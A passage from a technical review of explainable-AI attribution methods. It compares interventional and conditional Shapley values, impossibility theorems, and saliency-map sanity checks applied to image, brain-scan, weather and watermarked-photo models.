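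$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so whoever computes $v(S)$ has to fill in the missing ones. The interventional version draws them from the data without regard to the known features. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known features. With $\bar S$ for the missing features:

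$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

For example, the model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores its second input. Both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
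| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. When $x_2 = 1$, the expected value of $x_1$ is about 0.8, and the conditional version uses this. Its score for $x_2$ is the average of 0.8 (when $x_2$ is added first) and 0 (when it is added second), which is 0.4. Its score for $x_1$ is the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. The interventional scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

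So the conditional version credits a feature that the model ignores. As the correlation rises towards 1, however, a second model, $f(x) = x_2$, gives almost the same output as the first on all real data. The conditional scores of both models approach $(0.5, 0.5)$, while their interventional scores stay at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of filling in features agree only when the features are independent.

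### Loans and leukaemia genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the goal. They recommend interventional values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for learning about the process behind the data, and they give an example of each.

In the first case, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation needs to be of the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall.

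This result follows from the algebra. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ moves to its mean. The test also changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, whereas a real applicant who changes one feature may well change others too.

The gene example is a fairer test because its correct answer does not depend on either definition. The team used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and kept 1,000 genes. They picked 40 at random to be the causal ones and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. This kept the real correlations between genes while letting the team know which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many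 weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value under each definition. Both rankings beat a random order, and the conditional ranking included more causal genes at every list length.

The difference arises because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be causal. Interventional values give the dropped genes no credit, while conditional values spread credit across the group. Spreading credit also gives some to non-causal genes that are correlated with a causal one, but here the benefit outweighed the harm.

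Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net worked about as well as computing conditional values for the Lasso. The Elastic Net adds a second penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes, and its interventional values recovered more causal genes than the Lasso's interventional values did. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop, so a scientist may not need conditional values for a linear problem like this one. The paper compares the rankings with a random order but not with a ranking by correlation with the response, so it is hard to tell how much the Shapley calculation adds.

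A conditional ranking depends on which features the analyst chooses to explain, even when the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues used survey data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the list of features to explain, although the model never received it. Body mass index got a substantial conditional score, and the scores of the other features shrank.

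### Impossible inputs and unused features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version makes sense. They separate a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The attributes may cause one another in complicated ways, but the output depends only on the numbers. Setting one number by hand does not change the others, so they keep their ordinary distribution, which gives the interventional $v$. The argument needs no knowledge of causes in the outside world. The designers of the SHAP software wanted conditional values and settled for interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional values correct and warn against "improving" the software.

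Their experiments are less persuasive than their argument. They compared both versions with a known answer for linear models, and the interventional version had smaller errors, but the known answer they used, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, is itself the interventional value.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that interventional values rest on inputs that could never occur. For example, filling in the missing pixels of one handwritten digit from an image of another produces a splice of the two. The network was never trained on such images, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary.

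They built a test from records with 20 noisy readings of one hidden switch. In 99 percent of the records all the readings agree, and in the rest the first five show the opposite setting. A detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation should give the five odd readings the highest scores. The interventional explanation failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanation failed far less often. The interventional calculation fills in readings from a random record, which mixes the two settings of the switch and creates new outliers. The detector does respond to those mixtures, so the test shows only that interventional values are a poor guide to what is odd about a record, which is a question about the data.

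Frye and colleagues also show that interventional values can hide a dependence. They trained a network on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output caused by switching the recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on over 98.5 percent of the records. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional score barely moved. An auditor with only the interventional score could conclude that the dependence was gone. The conditional score is ambiguous too, because even a network that never received sex as an input would get a nonzero score if it relied on anything correlated with sex.

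For scientists, the most relevant result in the paper concerns a perfect model. If $f$ equals the true probability of the label given all the features, the conditional $v(S)$ equals the true probability given the features in $S$ alone:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

The formula no longer contains the model, and the scores measure how well each feature predicts the label. To check this on real data, Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from their answers about ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the ten, and averaged the gain in accuracy from adding each drug. These averages matched the conditional values of the original model.

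Even a perfect model's conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for a suppressor variable, because a variable can improve prediction in combination with others without being informative alone. For the two-channel decoder at the input $(3, 2)$, with normally distributed signal and heartbeat, the conditional values are $(1.25, -0.25)$.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Interventional Shapley values are not guaranteed to answer a question about the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know whether a prediction will rise, fall or stay the same when one feature changes somewhat. They cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

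The theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over a baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values have both. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, completeness alone fixes the score at $f(x) - f(0)$. Here are four models at $x = 2$:

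| Model | Output below 1.5 | Output from 1.5 up | Slope at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-x/3$ | $x - 2$ | 1 | 0 |
| B | $x/3$ | $2 - x$ | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | $3x - 5$ | $x - 2$ | 1 | 5 |

Around 2, model A rises, model B falls and model C stays flat, yet all three have the same score. Model D behaves identically to A around 2 but has a different score. The score depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which is far from 2.

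Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough. Then for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognising the second behaviour, and the specificity the worst-case chance of recognising the first. For every such rule,

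$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality.

This result covers the worst case, and training might never produce the models that cause the problem. Two further results suggest that other models have it too. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$ and a suitable baseline, the score has the opposite sign to the local slope between a quarter and a half of the time. The team also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the effect of changing one feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test is rather harsh because it evaluates single pixels, which people seldom interpret one at a time.

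The theorems do not cover several cases. All the usual methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient is correct for sufficiently small changes. A complete score also correctly measures the difference it is defined by, which in the table is the difference between the outputs at 2 and 0. Another option is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model with bounded slope responds to a small change in ten features. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this would not work for all the voxels of a brain scan.

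The theorem also does not apply to conditional Shapley values, because they violate its linearity condition. In the opening example, linearity would require a score of 0 for $x_2$, but the conditional score is 0.4. Conditional Shapley values are still no better at showing a user whether the model responds to a feature, because they can give credit to one the model ignores.

The theorems are more surprising than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. The paper calls them unsurprising because a linear summary obviously cannot capture a highly non-linear model, but models A and B have only two straight pieces each. The paper also proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

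### Quantities that the data can settle

Freiesleben and colleagues offer scientists a general rule that bears on the choice between the two versions. In a simple regression, each part of the model represents something about the subject being studied. In their example of pupils' grades, the expected mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network given all the pupils' attributes cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights represents anything about pupils, so any conclusion has to come from the behaviour of the whole network.

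They therefore recommend starting with a question about the phenomenon and checking that one could answer it from the joint distribution of features and label, before estimating anything with the model. They call methods that estimate such answers "property descriptors" and want each estimate to come with its uncertainty.

Interventional Shapley values fail at the second step. Two networks can make the same predictions on every real input and still have different interventional values, so no amount of data could determine which values are correct. Conditional values pass this step because a perfect model's conditional values depend only on the distribution of the data. In practice, they need an uncertainty estimate that covers both the model's error and the error in estimating how the features depend on one another. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*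 (2023) lists the need to estimate that dependence as a disadvantage of the conditional version.

### Both versions on 39,625 brain scans

Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, computed both versions for models trained on measures of brain structure. They used MRI scans from 39,625 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and took 179 measures of the volume, area, thickness or brightness of brain regions from each scan. They trained boosted decision trees, not deep networks, to predict age and scores on a short test of fluid intelligence (reasoning on unfamiliar problems). Among held-out participants, the models explained 58 percent of the variance in age but only 6 percent in test scores.

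For age, eight of the 15 features with the highest interventional scores measured the brightness of deep brain structures, such as the thalamus. The volumes of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities) also ranked highly. The conditional calculation is not feasible with 179 features, so Kropiunig and Sørensen sorted them into 16 anatomical groups. Among these groups, the ventricles ranked first, followed by the thalamus, the nucleus accumbens and the pallidum.

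The conditional rankings looked far more stable than the interventional ones, but most of this apparent advantage probably comes from grouping the measures. When the team trained new models on four separate quarters of the data, the rank correlations between the intelligence models were 0.81 to 0.90 for conditional values, which covered 16 groups, and 0.20 to 0.39 for interventional values, which covered 179 single measures. The team also ran a third method, SAGE, on both the groups and the single measures. SAGE divides up the model's accuracy instead of its individual predictions, and grouping alone raised its correlations from 0.14–0.36 to 0.71–0.87. Interventional values for the same 16 groups would have shown how much of the difference comes from grouping.

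Kropiunig and Sørensen prefer conditional values for learning about the brain, because nobody can enlarge one region while leaving the others as they are. This is a good reason if the question is about brains, but it doesn't apply to the interventions of Janzing and colleagues, which only change a model's inputs.

Shapley values explain predictions, which may be wrong, so the team also tested whether each group's scores were associated with people's actual ages in held-out data, a check few other studies make. They found an association for ten of the 16 groups. They found none for the pallidum, one of the four highest-ranked groups, though a test on 250 people could miss a weak association.

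An association in the data can be an artefact of preprocessing. Kropiunig and Sørensen first tried to remove the influence of head size from every brain measure before predicting intelligence. The correction introduced traces of head size into measures that had not been related to it, and because head size is correlated with the test score, irrelevant regions gained importance. They dropped the correction for the intelligence model. Conditional Shapley values would not have exposed the problem, because they describe the data after preprocessing.

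## Image classifiers with scrambled weights and shuffled labels

An attribution method produces a map for any network, including one that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this fact to test attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an untrained network gives the same map as a trained one, the map cannot show what the trained network learned.

The weight randomization test takes a trained network and an image:

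1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a second version, the team randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and randomized it in 17 blocks. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

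For the label randomization test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to more than 95 percent accuracy on them. Such a network can only memorize the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same after the diagnoses are randomized, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

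They measured the similarity between two maps in three ways. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of both maps by score and compares the orders, using either signed scores or their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of the two maps in small windows. The third measure makes a histogram of edge directions in each part of a map and correlates the two maps' histograms. When the team compared gradient maps with pure noise, each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

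The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. For one network that predicted children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same architecture with random weights.

In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible after the team randomized several blocks, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the team randomized the top layers.

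Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. The maps looked strikingly similar to this output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A network with a single random 3-by-3 filter shows how edges can appear in a map. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge their states differ, which makes the edge visible in the map.

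### Why maps survive without the model

Multiplying the gradient by the input puts the image into the map. In a picture of a digit, a fifth of the pixels might be ink, with value 1, and the rest background, with value 0. Two independent sets of random numbers can stand in for the gradients of two networks, each multiplied by the picture to make a map. With signs included, the rank correlation between the two maps is zero on average. With absolute values, it is about 0.98, because every ink pixel outranks every background pixel in both maps.

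Many brain scans have the same structure, because software removes the skull and sets everything outside the brain to zero. For such scans, a high rank correlation between absolute scores may mean only that both maps have the shape of a brain.

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, but it partly reconstructs it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one layer of random filters. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ a filter, and $V_i$ the weight that connects the filter's response at this patch to the class score. Up to a constant, the patch contributes

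$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\; \mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)\top} y > 0\big]\; w^{(i)}$$

to the map. The middle factor keeps the filters that point in roughly the same direction as the patch. If the filter weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $c$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Because guided backpropagation discards the negative $V_i$, all the terms add up and the image reappears, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. In an ordinary gradient the $V_i$ keep their signs, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise.

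Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a cat. A random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable cat with guided backpropagation and noise with the plain gradient. A fully connected network produced noise with both methods, because each of its units receives the whole image and far more units are needed for the average to converge. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, its guided backpropagation map was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

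Training changes the reconstruction but does not make it specific to a class. Trained filters in the early layers respond to edges, so featureless patches disappear and a filtered copy of the image remains. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of the VGG-16 classifier and randomized the layers above them, the guided map hardly changed. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided map hardly changed.

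A different mechanism affects variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that pass on only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector towards the same direction. Suppose that each layer has two units and applies

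$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the relevance starts as $(1, 0)$ for the class "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "dog". The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0 at the start, 0.80 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. By then the choice of class can do little more than rescale the map.

Sixt and colleagues fed random relevance vectors into the top of several image classifiers and measured how similar the vectors had become near the input. For nearly all methods that modify backpropagation, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic form of LRP and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the team removed this interaction from DeepLIFT, its vectors converged too.

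PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two attempts to extend activation patterns to deep networks, are among the methods that converge. Sixt and colleagues remark that this may even be desirable for PatternNet, which aims to recover the signal in the data. But a map that is the same for every class cannot show which signal belongs to which label. Sixt and colleagues are also not very concerned about a study that used positive-only LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, because local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. Even so, such a map is evidence of what the early layers respond to, and only weak evidence of how the network reached a diagnosis.

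They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomized. The original figures therefore overstate the failure, but in the corrected runs the maps still barely changed when the last layer was randomized. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a broader account, in which the maps are stable because they align with the input. This account covers guided backpropagation, to which the argument about non-negative matrices does not apply.

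Some repairs add class information in a final step. Gupta and Arora (2019) computed a map for every possible label and removed pixels that lost a competition between the labels, which helped existing methods pass the tests. Sixt and colleagues examined two other repairs, which contrast one class with the rest, and found that they made the maps more class-specific but did not remove the underlying convergence.

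### Noise, skip connections and large activations

The weight randomization test often disagrees with occlusion tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) blurred the patches of each image with the highest attribution scores and recorded how far the class score fell in three image classifiers. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the influential patches much better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did, but they did worse than those three methods under weight randomization.

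Noise explains part of the disagreement. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance within a window and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated maps have a covariance near zero, which makes this factor very small. A "method" that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps owe some of their good results to it.

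Randomizing from the top down also leaves much of the network working. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a lawn, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lawn blank both before and after randomization. Strongly active units also keep their influence when the weights are redrawn at random. Suppose two groups of equal size feed a neuron, and the units in one are ten times as active as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution after the redraw is positive, a formula from Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group's total will exceed it only about 3 percent of the time.

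Skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, have a similar effect. In the network ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated, because much of the signal bypassed the layer. A faithful map should then change only a little, so a method could score better on the test only by being less faithful.

Five of the paper's six authors had helped to develop LRP, which does badly under the test, but their argument about noise is easy to verify and holds regardless. Their argument about intact lower layers is more limited. It accounts for maps that survive randomization of the top layers, but not for a guided backpropagation map that looks the same when every weight is random. Removal tests do not settle which methods are better either. Sixt and colleagues cite results from Remove and Retrain in which Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation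 both did worse than a random ranking.

Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has any effect, not to rank methods.

### Tasks with one object in the picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and the map of a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps then agree even if the method is sound.

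They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the images, and the network had to tell whether the image was complete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks reached 99 percent accuracy. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In these tasks, guided backpropagation maps of trained networks looked clearly different from those of random networks. When an image contained two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant one.

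The evidence is a set of example images without similarity scores, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It also fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches appear in the reconstruction. If training on the task makes those layers ignore baboons, the baboon disappears from it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

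Unfortunately, aligned brain scans resemble the ordinary digit images more than the images of the espresso and the baboon, because each scan or digit image contains one centred object of nearly constant shape.

These objections are better reasons to trust the methods in general than to trust any particular map. If a trained network and a random one produce the same maps for a set of brain scans, the method may be flawed, the lower layers may explain the match, or all sensible maps of these scans may look alike. In each case, the map would have been the same without training, so it is not evidence of what the network learned.

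Passing these tests shows much less than failing them. The two-channel decoder from Haufe and colleagues, which has weights of 1 and −1, is a simple example. Its gradient equals its weights, so randomizing the weights changes the gradient completely, and shuffling the labels shrinks it towards zero. The gradient therefore passes both tests, but it gives the channel that records only the heartbeat as large a score as the informative channel.

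### Smooth and efficient versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) try to fix three faults in the weight randomization test: the rescaling of maps by their extreme values and the use of absolute scores, the order in which layers are randomized, and similarity measures that favor noisy maps. They address the first with an existing method that divides each map by its typical magnitude and keeps the signs. For the other two, they developed two new versions of the test, first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

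To deal with noise, the smooth version adds small random disturbances to the input and averages the maps of 50 such copies before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers do not keep passing the same features to the upper ones. Gradient maps did worse under this version, as expected if noise had inflated their earlier scores, while guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind accounts for only a small part of the original differences.

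The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes all the weights at once, which makes the order of the layers irrelevant, and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. Disorder here means the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

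In the second formula, $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the random network's. A method that always outputs random numbers now scores about zero, because its maps are equally disordered for both networks. In tests of ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best.

This version has its own limitation, because a histogram does not record where the attribution scores are. If randomization moved a bright spot from the hippocampus to the cerebellum and changed nothing else, the measured difference would be zero, as it would be for an unchanged map.

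Researchers now use such tests on scientific data. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied the efficient version to classifiers of remote-sensing images, and other groups have run weight randomization on models of EEG, fMRI and ECG recordings. The result can depend on the similarity measure, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of classifiers for retinal scans, one network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after its weights were randomized. But the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and their highest-scoring tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

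### A weather model during Hurricane Laura

The similarity between two maps is hard to interpret without knowing how similar they would be if training had contributed nothing. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) provide this comparison for a weather model in *GNN-VIEW*. GNN-VIEW is an interactive tool for inspecting forecasting networks that pass information along a graph laid over the globe. They demonstrated it on a network that takes the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later.

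They looked at a forecast for a point in the southern United States on 27 August 2020, six hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall. The model predicted the temperature at low altitude well and the rainfall badly. Integrated Gradients attributed the temperature forecast mostly to the temperature around the same point six hours earlier. For rainfall, many inputs had similar scores. Temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) at higher altitudes scored highest, while moisture and wind scored very low. The team suggests that the model may have fallen back on large-scale circulation patterns.

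To test the maps, they randomized all the weights five times, using a different seed each time. They compared the trained network's map with each random network's map, and the random networks' maps with one another. They also compared the maps with the input. They used ordinary correlation rather than rank correlation. Most scores are close to zero, which would inflate the rank correlation, as the blank background does for digits.

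The random networks' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's map. The same was true of the rankings of input variables, and the team found this pattern both for 50 random forecasts and for 50 with large errors. If the trained network's map came from the same distribution as the random networks' maps, the two similarities would be about equal.

A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that the map $m_k$ of random network $k$ has a part $c$ that comes from the input and the architecture, and a part $n_k$ that comes from its particular weights. The trained network's map $t$ contains some multiple of $c$ plus a part $\ell$ of its own:

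$$m_k = c + n_k, \qquad t = b\,c + \ell$$

If $c$, $\ell$ and the various $n_k$ are uncorrelated, the correlation between two random maps, $\rho_{RR}$, is the share of a random map's variance that comes from $c$. The correlation between the trained map and a random one is $\rho_{TR} = \mathrm{corr}(t, c)\sqrt{\rho_{RR}}$, so the share of the trained map's variance that comes from $c$ is

$$\mathrm{corr}(t, c)^2 = \frac{\rho_{TR}^2}{\rho_{RR}}$$

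With the made-up values $\rho_{RR} = 0.5$ and $\rho_{TR} = 0.3$, the input and the architecture account for 50 percent of a random map and 18 percent of the trained one. Whenever $\rho_{TR}$ is positive and smaller than $\rho_{RR}$, they account for some of the trained map, but a smaller share than of a random map.

One source of the common part is a skip connection that copies the target's previous value directly to the output, so that value affects the forecast whatever the other weights are. The map correctly shows this effect, but some of the temperature forecast's reliance on recent local temperature was built into the architecture and did not have to be learned.

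The remaining part, $\ell$, includes anything the network learned about the weather, but also whatever is peculiar to this one trained network, such as traces of its initial weights. Lucatelli and colleagues tested a single trained model, so they could not separate these peculiarities from patterns that every well-trained network would learn. Comparing the maps of several trained networks would separate them.

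The spatial maps were almost uncorrelated with the input, but the rankings of variables partly followed the size of the inputs. The team therefore set each of the 166 input fields to its average in turn and recorded how much the forecast changed. The Integrated Gradients scores predicted these changes better than the size of the inputs did. This is good evidence that the rankings describe the model, though the test favors Integrated Gradients because the team also used average weather as the method's baseline. The test doesn't show whether the large-scale circulation governs rainfall in a hurricane, and the team presents its explanation of the bad forecast as a hypothesis to test.

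## Watermarked photographs and attribution that follows image contrast

Part of the reputation of attribution maps comes from a study in which they highlighted a photographer's watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics of small image patches into a linear model. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82 and 80 percent, but LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network and the lower left corner of the image for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner.

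The team then removed the tag, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier reported a horse. These edits show that the classifier used the tag. The team got the idea for them from the map, and many people concluded that attribution maps can reveal what a model has learned. But the tag is also bright and sharp-edged, so the map might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not used it.

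### One watermark and three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset, which differ only in who gets a translucent, light-coloured logo near the top of the picture:

- **Confounded:** 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats.
- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats.
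- **No watermark:** none of the pictures.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture (0.5 for guessing).

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
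| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks clearly use the watermark as a shortcut, since they do best when it predicts the class and lose 0.13 when it does not. The balanced networks do equally well in every case. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the maps of these two groups should differ greatly.

### How much importance the watermark received

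The team computed maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two forms of LRP and Deconvolution. Some of these methods are closely related. Gradient SHAP with a baseline of zeros is close to a random approximation of Integrated Gradients, and LRP-ε, the basic form of LRP, is close to gradient times input. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation, sends back every positive signal, whether or not the unit was active. The team compared these maps with two images that don't depend on the network: the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges, and the picture itself.

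They mapped each test picture twice, with and without the watermark, took absolute values, and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12 percent, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark receives about 24 percent of the total importance. The largest possible RIW is about 8.3.

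Clark and colleagues set out what they would expect under several explanations. If importance follows information about the class, the confounded networks should have a much higher RIW than the others. If it follows suppressor variables, which a network uses to remove noise from other inputs, the balanced networks should also have a high RIW. If it follows novelty, only the networks trained without watermarks should react to one. If it follows salience, meaning low-level prominence such as brightness, contrast or sharp edges, the RIW should rise whenever the watermark is present, however the network was trained. They also allowed for a mixture of these explanations, or for none of them.

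Here are the averages for watermarked pictures, with cats and dogs combined:

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The picture itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

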